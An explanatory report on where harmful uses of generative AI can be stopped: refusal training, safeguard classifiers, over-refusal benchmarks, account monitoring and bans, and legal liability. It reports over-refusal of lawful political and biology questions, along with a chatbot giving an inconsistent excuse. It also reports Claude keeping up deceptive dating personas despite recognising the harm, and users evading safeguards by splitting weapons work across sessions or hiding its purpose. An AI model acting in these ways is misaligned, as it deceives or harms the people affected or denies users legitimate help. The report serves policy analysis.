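# Where to stop harmful uses of AI: model refusals, monitoring after release, and who should answer in law

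## Where a harmful use of an AI model can be stopped, and by whom

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A model that retouches wedding photographs can also turn a stranger's photograph into a fake nude, and among the users of a chatbot that explains chemistry to students, a few will want to make a poison. The companies behind these models try to stop such uses in two broad ways. They can have the model refuse the request, or they can let it answer, monitor how people use it, and act against those who misuse it by closing their accounts, reporting crimes and removing what they have published. Legislators and courts have begun to decide which of these measures companies must take, and who is liable when they all fail.

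Developers mostly agree that some uses should be off limits. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 model developers, which are binding terms on what users may not do, and counted 127 different prohibitions. Harassment or abuse appeared in 26 of the policies, and harm to children, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), in 21. But a written prohibition doesn't prevent misuse by itself, and Klyman found that developers seldom explain how they enforce theirs. Enforcement happens at particular points between the training of a model and the spread of its output, and different companies control different points.

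### The parties

The *developer* is the company that trains a model. The *deployer* offers the model to users inside a product, such as a chatbot or a photo app. The *user* is the person who makes the request, and the *host* is a service, such as a social network, that stores or displays what people post.

One company can hold several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give the example of OpenAI, which trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. OpenAI also took on some of a host's work with Sora 2, a video model it launched in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card, safety filters scanned users' comments as well as their prompts and videos. In the case of Grok, the xAI chatbot that made sexualised images of real people inside the social network X, the developer, deployer and host all had the same owner.

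In other cases, different companies hold these roles. A small firm can rent a developer's model and build an app on it, for example, so that the firm manages the user accounts and receives the complaints while the developer controls the training. Klyman notes that contracts between developers and such partners often restrict what the partners' customers may do, but it is unclear how much those terms differ from the developers' own policies.

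Some of these terms have different meanings in the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name (the text is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). A "deployer" is closer to a customer. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a company whose recruiters polish their texts with Microsoft's Copilot. The small firm with the rented model, a deployer in the sense used here, will usually be a provider under the Act.

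### One request, from training to takedown

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his neighbour to an image app and asks it to edit the picture so that she appears naked, a use commonly called nudification. If the app complies, he posts the result on a social network. Somebody could stop him or limit the damage at five points.

| Point | Safeguard | Who controls it | What that party can see | Before or after the harm |
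|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusal | Developer | Training examples, nothing of this user | Before |
| Request and answer | Blocking classifier | Deployer | The prompt, the uploaded photograph, the finished image | Before |
| Account | Monitoring, then a ban | Deployer | Conversations and behaviour over time | After this image, before the next one |
| Police | Referral | Deployer reports, police decide what follows | The flagged conversations and the account | After this image, perhaps before something worse |
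| Post | Takedown | Host | The post and any complaints, but not the prompt | After |

The developer gets the first chance to stop a harmful use, long before the man opens the app. It can filter the training data to include fewer explicit pictures, and it can train the model to decline some requests. According to the technical report that Klyman quotes, OpenAI did both with GPT-4, reducing the erotic material in the data and then tuning the model to refuse certain instructions. A refusal here means that the model, because of its training, declines all or part of a request. It takes effect before any harm is done, and nobody has to watch the user. But the model has only the conversation to go on, which may not reveal whether the woman in the photograph is a neighbour who knows nothing about the request or a professional who has signed a release.

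Of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample, 12 had released the weights of their main model (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download. When someone runs such a model on a home computer, no deployer is involved, so nobody screens the requests and there is no account to close.

The man in the example uses a commercial app, where his request goes through a blocking classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and can stop them before the user receives anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of its image products, describes the steps. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. A second program, the monitor, then examines the text and any uploaded picture. The system also analyses the two together, which matters here because a photograph of a clothed woman in a garden looks harmless without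 the user's instructions. If the image model produces something, the monitor inspects it before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, with one of the product's two models, 10.4% of prompts ended in a harmless picture, the filters stopped 89.1%, and 0.52% would have shown the user a forbidden image. For political images, 90.4% ended in a harmless picture and 9.2% were blocked. Preventing forbidden sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on the filters, although the test does not show how the image model would behave without them, since the first check blocks requests before they reach it. The 0.52% is a rough figure, because a single failure in 193 prompts would produce it. OpenAI also counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" separately, and 1.64% got through in that category.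 All these prompts were deliberate attacks, so the rates do not apply to everyday use.

A blocking classifier resembles monitoring in that it runs while the product is in use and the deployer can change it overnight without retraining anything. For the user, though, it has the effect of a refusal, because he asks for a picture and doesn't get one. OpenAI calls the first check in its image products "upstream refusal", and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card attributes those refusals, for the previous version, to safety classifiers. Klyman draws the same boundary, separating rules for the model, which a developer can impose through training or a classifier, from rules for users, which it enforces with usage limits and bans. The rest of this report therefore groups blocking classifiers with refusal.

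If the picture gets through, the deployer has a record of the user's activity, which the model lacked. A man who has uploaded forty women's photographs in a week is much easier to judge than a man who has uploaded one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement mainly about violence, describes how the company uses such records. Automated tools flag suspicious activity, using methods such as classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI disables the account, bans the same person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones; the user can appeal. This comes too late for the neighbour, whose picture already exists, but it may protect the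 next woman.

The deployer can also report the user to the police or another authority. OpenAI reserves such reports for conversations that indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and says that most enforcement stays between the company and the user. A fake nude of a woman would not obviously meet that test on its own, but it might if the user also talked of waiting outside her house. Like a ban, punishment through the courts comes only after the injury, and Curl and Rozenshtein add that anonymous accounts and foreign servers can make it expensive or impossible to identify the culprit.

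Once the man posts the picture, the host is the party that can act, but it knows the least about how the picture was made. It has the image, the caption and the account, but not the prompt, and it may not be able to tell that the image is synthetic. Developers can help a little by marking their images, as OpenAI does with provenance metadata and an invisible watermark. Curl and Rozenshtein call such platforms "the final major chokepoint", because even a successful forgery does limited damage if nobody distributes it. In practice the host often waits for a complaint. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, object that the EU's rules depend on victims finding the images and filing reports themselves. Those rules also set no fixed deadline for removal, whereas American and British rules now require it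 within 48 hours, which still leaves ample time for people to copy the file.

Other companies, such as app stores and search engines, are peripheral to this chain but lead people to nudification tools. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

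### The legal vocabulary

Most of the terms for arguing about AI companies come from the law on hosts, the services that carry content posted by their users. *Intermediary liability* is the law on when a service is legally responsible for what its users do through it. A *safe harbour* protects a service from that liability if it meets stated conditions. A common condition is *notice and takedown*, which requires a host to remove content after someone reports it or risk liability. American law is more generous to hosts. Curl and Rozenshtein summarise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as making platforms immune from liability for what their users post.

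A host can err by taking down lawful content (*overremoval*) or by failing to act on content or conduct that the law or the service's own rules forbid (*underenforcement*). A model can make an error similar to overremoval by declining a legitimate request it should have answered (*over-refusal*).

### Two positions

Some people want to prevent the harm before the model answers. Their case is easiest to make for injuries that nobody can undo, such as a sexual forgery of a private person. The EU has taken this approach to nudification. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology,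 said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough". Britain has also created criminal offences aimed at toolmakers, which the Home Office explains to the police in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Bans still need enforcing, however. A day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

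The other camp favours a *permissive model*, one that answers most requests and relies on later safeguards to prevent or respond to misuse. It argues that most people who ask about weapons, drugs or sex have lawful reasons, and that a refusal turns them away along with the few who do not. The person who decides to post a deepfake is often best placed to avoid the harm, and can do so with almost no effort. Curl and Rozenshtein add that penalising users lets developers keep releasing general-purpose tools without answering for every abuse of them. Some critics of refusal go further and deny that safety is a property of the model at all. The obvious objection to relying on penalties is that the person shown in a deepfake gains little from a rule that takes effect only after her colleagues have seen it.

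Large providers use both model refusals and monitoring after release. OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions that would enable violence, but to answer historical or preventive questions without operational detail, an approach known as *safe completion*. It then monitors use, bans users and occasionally calls the police. Even the European ban on AI nudification apps allows both methods. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the ban covers companies that market a system without reasonable safety measures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the measures that count.

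The choice of safeguard should therefore depend on the harm. Blocking seems to suit the neighbour's case, since one request usually reveals the purpose and one image does the damage. A stalker who spends three weeks asking ordinary questions about train times, door locks and a woman's employer sends no request that a filter would block, and only someone who can read the whole record has much chance of noticing the pattern.

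## Refusing before the answer: how it works and what it costs

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across large amounts of text, which teaches it little about which requests to decline. Developers add refusals afterwards through further training, and some also add a classifier around the finished model to block harmful content. Both methods also block legitimate questions, which affects some groups, such as biologists, far more than others.

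### How a model learns to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses a written policy to train its models to answer safely. Each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has a specification that defines a safe answer. The researchers give a model the request and the specification, and tell it to consult the specification before answering. They record its reasoning and its answer, and a second model that can also read the specification filters out the unsafe examples. The researchers then remove the specification from the remaining examples and train the model on them, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory.

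The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, a scoring program called a reward model rates each answer, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The ratings are often based on comparisons in which people, or another model, pick the better of two answers. In OpenAI's older method, the score depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused.

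That works for openly malicious requests. For others, the outcome can depend on wording, as Yuan and colleagues show with a question about fireworks. The user wants the electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full and recommended components when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same information was requested more bluntly.

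A display technician may need these numbers, and so may someone building a bomb. Both could type the same sentence, so the model can't tell from the wording which of them is asking. A stricter model would refuse them both, leaving the technician without an answer, and a laxer one would answer them both. Telling them apart takes information from outside the question, such as a licence, an employer, or what else they have been asking about.

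### Safe completion

OpenAI's solution, safe completion, was to grade the answer instead of the request. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully. If a question touches on restricted material, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative.

The reward in the reinforcement stage is a product of two scores between 0 and 1:

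reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that points the user to the right safety standards might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get the same reward as a perfectly safe but useless one. The safety score also falls gradually as answers become less safe, so the model loses less reward for a borderline answer than for a flagrant one.

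OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves operate, the model now gives an overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who says they intend to hurt someone, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else.

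Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first product to use safe completion. In the experimental models, safe completion made answers to dual-use questions safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two products differ in many other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the training method.

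Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated graders. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On a set of biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's could have caused moderate or high harm, against 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

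The scoring exaggerates the largest gain in helpfulness, which was more than a point on a four-point scale and came on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, so a model that adds advice to its refusals gains a point almost automatically. The matched experiment also showed a small loss of safety on malicious requests for illicit help, which the researchers attributed to less severe failures.

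Safe completion doesn't help everyone with a legitimate question, either. GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks numbers, pointed to the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank. A technician who happened to phrase the question well got more from o3. Even so, *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives.

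### Classifiers around the model

Determined users sometimes get past a model's trained refusals, so developers want a second barrier for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a single detailed answer could matter a great deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one from a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content, which it calls a constitution. For example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to acquire restricted ones.

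*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the list becomes a filter. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these for variety, mix in harmless material, and train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is being written and can cut it off mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

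Claude alone refused 14% of attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, while Claude with the classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on the company's Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, with prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the test used an early prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the result against human attackers and the modest increase in refusals come from different systems.

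Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs 3.5% of the computing that the older safeguard did. It reads the request and answer together instead of separately. An initial check screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. This check takes very little computing, reusing calculations Claude makes anyway while writing.

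In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. The researchers compared this with the original 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the fall. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. At the older rate, they would have found three or four. The newer system is probably harder to break, though one discovery is thin evidence of how much harder. Skilled testers did find ways past an intermediate version, with considerable effort.

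One request in 2,000 is also an average over everything people ask Claude, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for biology and cybersecurity. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions had no fallbacks. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly in science.

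Some of the blocked questions were ordinary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic expected the difference to show in questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Because it could make this cut within two months of release, most of the earlier fallbacks were plainly not needed to keep weapons information safe.

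When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it accepted that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. For the next model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, in part because the company had started to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Some of that reduction came from changing the rule, since blocking a request to find vulnerabilities was once correct and now counts as an error. The company also opened an access programme for biology. Such a programme can establish who is asking, which was the missing fact in the fireworks question.

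### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it declines. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes questions like how to kill a Python process, which means closing a program. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues in 2024, does the same with tens of thousands of machine-written requests.

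*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent six current text models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them harmless. The older over-refusal collections were close to saturated, meaning that they do little to distinguish between models.

Models that listen to speech refuse harmless requests much more often. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests these models, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Every model's average rate fell when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how the models use context.

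Developers publish their own results in system cards. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. A microbiologist can learn little from either statement. Fable 5 could do very well on Anthropic's chosen topics and still block nearly every biology question that Vals AI sent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* logs classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals. That makes sense for studying a model but not for choosing a product, so a buyer needs to know whether a score covers the model alone or the whole service.

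Graders also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses an automated judge with a five-level scale. Level 1 is a direct answer, level 3 is a plain refusal, and level 5 is a refusal that also lectures the user or rules out safe related topics. GPT-5's reply about fireworks would probably be rated level 2, where the model withholds what was requested but offers a useful substitute. A test that recorded only whether the model refused might count that reply as a refusal or as an answer. As more developers adopt safe completion, refusal rates can fall without users getting any more of what they asked for.

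### Lawful speech that chatbots refuse

Political speech tests refusals differently because the requests may offend people and yet be legal. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, first audited chatbots in early 2024. According to *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, the chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts on controversial topics and often argued for one side of a question but not the other. The think tank repeated the audit in 2025 and found a refusal rate of about 25%, it reported in an article for the American free-speech group FIRE.

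In a larger audit, The Future of Free Speech (2025) sent the same 64 lawful prompts to eight models between August and September of that year. Some prompts asked for the arguments behind a position on questions such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's sport or whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Others asked for a Facebook post promoting such a position. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered.

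| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

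The American and European models always explained the arguments and refused only when the user wanted something to publish. The two Chinese models also refused to explain the arguments, but only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Anthropic had changed the most since 2024, when its model wrote none of the requested posts. The auditors chose the topics and sent each prompt only once, in English, so small differences between models mean little.

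*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether models refuse more often when the government being criticised punishes criticism. It was published by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram and is funded by a trust that Meta pays into. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places, five of which, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively punish such criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about those five and 14% of requests about the rest, although the queries came from Australia. Someone organising a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government may therefore get less help than someone protesting against the British one.

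Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both groups, 23% and 24%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 16% and 59%. The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, which suggests that the refusals came from the models and not from a blocking classifier. The researchers could not determine the cause. Another university study, which PBS describes alongside the Board's, points to government-influenced training text in other languages.

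Results like these go out of date quickly because companies change their models and policies without much notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system for tracking refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. A continuous record of this kind would be more useful to a regulator than an occasional ranking.

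### What developers say about their policies

The Future of Free Speech accepts that developers have reasons to be careful: legal duties, their reputations, and the danger that someone will use a model to incite violence or produce CSAM. It objects that the written rules are too vague to show whether a given refusal serves any of those ends. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, but only Mistral defined precisely whom they protect, and none explained what legitimate aim the restriction served. The auditors judged these rules by international human rights law, which they acknowledge doesn't bind companies.

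OpenAI sets out its reasoning in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI said an earlier version was meant to cover every reason it wants its models to refuse. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes it on political topics: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

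OpenAI doesn't expect the model to prevent misuse by itself. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, as summarised in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, lists usage policies, testing and monitoring as complements to the Spec. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is much broader than the lists behind its classifiers. In it, Anthropic also tells the model that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude have their own.

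Anthropic also proposes a way to decide cases like the fireworks question. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across the whole group. It should decline some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million means harm, while other requests are safe enough to answer even if most senders have bad motives. This replaces an unanswerable question about one stranger's intent with a rough estimate of how many senders mean harm and how much is at stake. The estimate also depends on what happens after the answer. A model can answer more of the doubtful requests if somebody is monitoring accounts, but it can't count on monitoring if anyone can download the weights and run them at home.

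### Refusal and takedown from the user's side

A refusal, unlike a takedown, stops the harmful image from being made. When an image app refuses a user's request to undress a neighbour in a photograph, there is no picture for her to find and report, and she probably never learns that someone tried.

For the person who made the request, a refusal is in some ways milder than having a post deleted. Nothing they have published disappears, and they can rephrase the question or try a competitor. But they may get a worse explanation. Since 2024, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta has told users why it removed their content, including when a government requested it. A chatbot generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against the Turkish president, it claimed to follow a rule covering "any political figure, regardless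 of country", yet it wrote the flyer about Donald Trump on all five attempts.

Appeals against refusals are even rarer. The Future of Free Speech found that several providers give reasons for refusals, but the appeals it describes are for suspended accounts. A student who is refused an answer about a virus has nobody to ask for a review. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users clearly when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the restriction. Users of products built on another company's model would need this most, since they may not know which model refused them.

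Sometimes users can't tell that a safeguard has limited the answer. Fable 5 launched with visible biology and cybersecurity blocks, but also with an invisible safeguard against helping to develop advanced AI models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

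## Answering first, then watching for misuse

A company that lets its model answer doubtful requests has to find misuse afterwards, among huge numbers of ordinary conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this in broadly the same way. Software searches for warning signs, people examine some of what it finds, and the company closes accounts. This can expose schemes that no single refusal would stop, though often only after they have done some damage.

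### From a flag to a ban

Some of the automated tools that OpenAI described in April 2026, such as blocklists and hash-matching, detect only what somebody has already catalogued. Classifiers estimate whether new material resembles misuse. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering.

Simpler tools such as hash-matching still produce most reports of CSAM. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026). Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material produced 2,018.

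When an exchange is flagged, a trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss the flag, pass the exchange on for closer review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the user meant. A crime novelist and a man with a grudge, for example, may both ask how long the police take to reach a remote farmhouse.

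If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, including through the user's other accounts, and it reviews the decision if the user appeals. It decides separately whether to call the police, a question raised by the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

In Anthropic's most serious cases, according to its *Threat Intelligence*, investigators also try to establish who is behind the activity, then use what they learn to improve the company's classifiers and policies. Their leads come from Anthropic's own tools, partners and public sources. For services covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists user reports as a source.

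Google also disables malicious accounts, but its published rules give more detail about what it stores. *Abuse monitoring* sets a 55-day period for keeping the requests that other companies' software sends to Google's models through the Gemini API, along with their context and the answers. Authorised employees may read flagged content and correct the monitoring software's classification.

Whether Google Cloud stores every prompt depends on the model. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* says that Google may log a customer's prompts if classifiers detect something suspicious. For models it designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and customers may be unable to opt out. If logging starts only after a suspicious message, investigators may be unable to recover the harmless-looking messages that led up to it.

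Most bans have little to do with dangerous plots. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, including those of people who broke its terms of service or connected from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts and reversed about 4% of the bans that users appealed (Anthropic, 2025). The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes or that it reviews appeals more generously. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because about 97% of banned users never appeal.

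### What a record of conversations adds

Much misuse consists of requests that would seem ordinary from anyone else. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a large share of it as "gray zone" tasks, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website.

A Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for openly malicious programs, and the model refused. The developer then asked for components that also have legitimate uses, such as code that reads login details saved in a browser or uploads files through the messaging app Telegram. The developer kept returning to the same code in different conversations and from several accounts, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. People linked to the accounts had also posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. OpenAI closed the accounts and found no sign that ChatGPT had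 given their users abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere.

The requests can be even more ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to look up suppliers and to write price enquiries and tender documents. A filter that blocked such requests would also block a great deal of legitimate purchasing work. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

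Sometimes the content is entirely lawful and the only deception is about who is behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably at a Chinese technology company, that asked ChatGPT for comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. The strips drew on reporting in a legitimate American newspaper, and an American campaigner could have made the same request. The group posted them from fake accounts, posing as Americans. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for the same users, because the harmful purpose was clear from those requests.

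Investigators can also compare accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news in Bengali for livestreams. A program named "fake_news_3.py" requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic has built detectors for such patterns so that it can recognise the operation if it returns under another name.

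Habits of this kind may now be a better way to identify dangerous users than expertise. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill.

A company that also runs other services may see what a user does after its AI answers. According to SecurityBrief UK, a hacking group used Google's Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials. Google later observed phishing attempts, messages meant to trick people into giving up their passwords, against the same accounts. It then disabled assets linked to the group. The phishing made the purpose of the searches clear, but by then the targets were already receiving the messages.

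### What had happened before the ban

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these profiles sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio also paid real people to appear on video calls, so that suspicious customers would see a human face.

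Refusals did almost nothing to stop the studio. Its standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic closed the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. Anthropic doesn't report how long the apps had been running or what their customers had lost.

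A weapons group in northern Yemen met more resistance when it used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group got around the blocks by hiding what the software was for and dividing the work between sessions, so that no single session showed the whole project. Before Anthropic banned it, the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but it had already built a set of simulation tools that runs without Claude.

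In the third case, a smear campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to smear Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to become Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently started without ChatGPT's help.

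The report included a hashtag, which OpenAI used to find posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Hardly anyone had seen them. According to the user's progress report, social networks had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in its first few days. So the refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, the social networks removed much of the campaign, and investigators learned what was going on from the conversation record. OpenAI would probably have learned much less if it had banned the user at the first refusal, but waiting lets a user with bad intentions keep a useful tool.

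In all these cases, the company eventually noticed the misuse. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but nobody knows how many it missed, so the count can't show whether its monitoring works well. Reports also seldom give the time from first misuse to ban. The durations Anthropic does give are long enough to matter. For example, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

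Monitoring seems to miss some misuse. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. By then, the Cambodian network behind the scam may have reached hundreds of targets. Its members wrote that victims had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude helped Chinese security officials over many sessions, and no safeguard intervened.

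Companies could use reports from outsiders to estimate roughly how much misuse they miss. Suppose WhatsApp and others reported 50 scam networks to OpenAI in a year, and OpenAI had already found 20 of them. That would suggest OpenAI catches about 40% of the networks that outsiders can see. The estimate wouldn't cover networks that nobody sees, but it would still be more informative than a list of the networks OpenAI caught.

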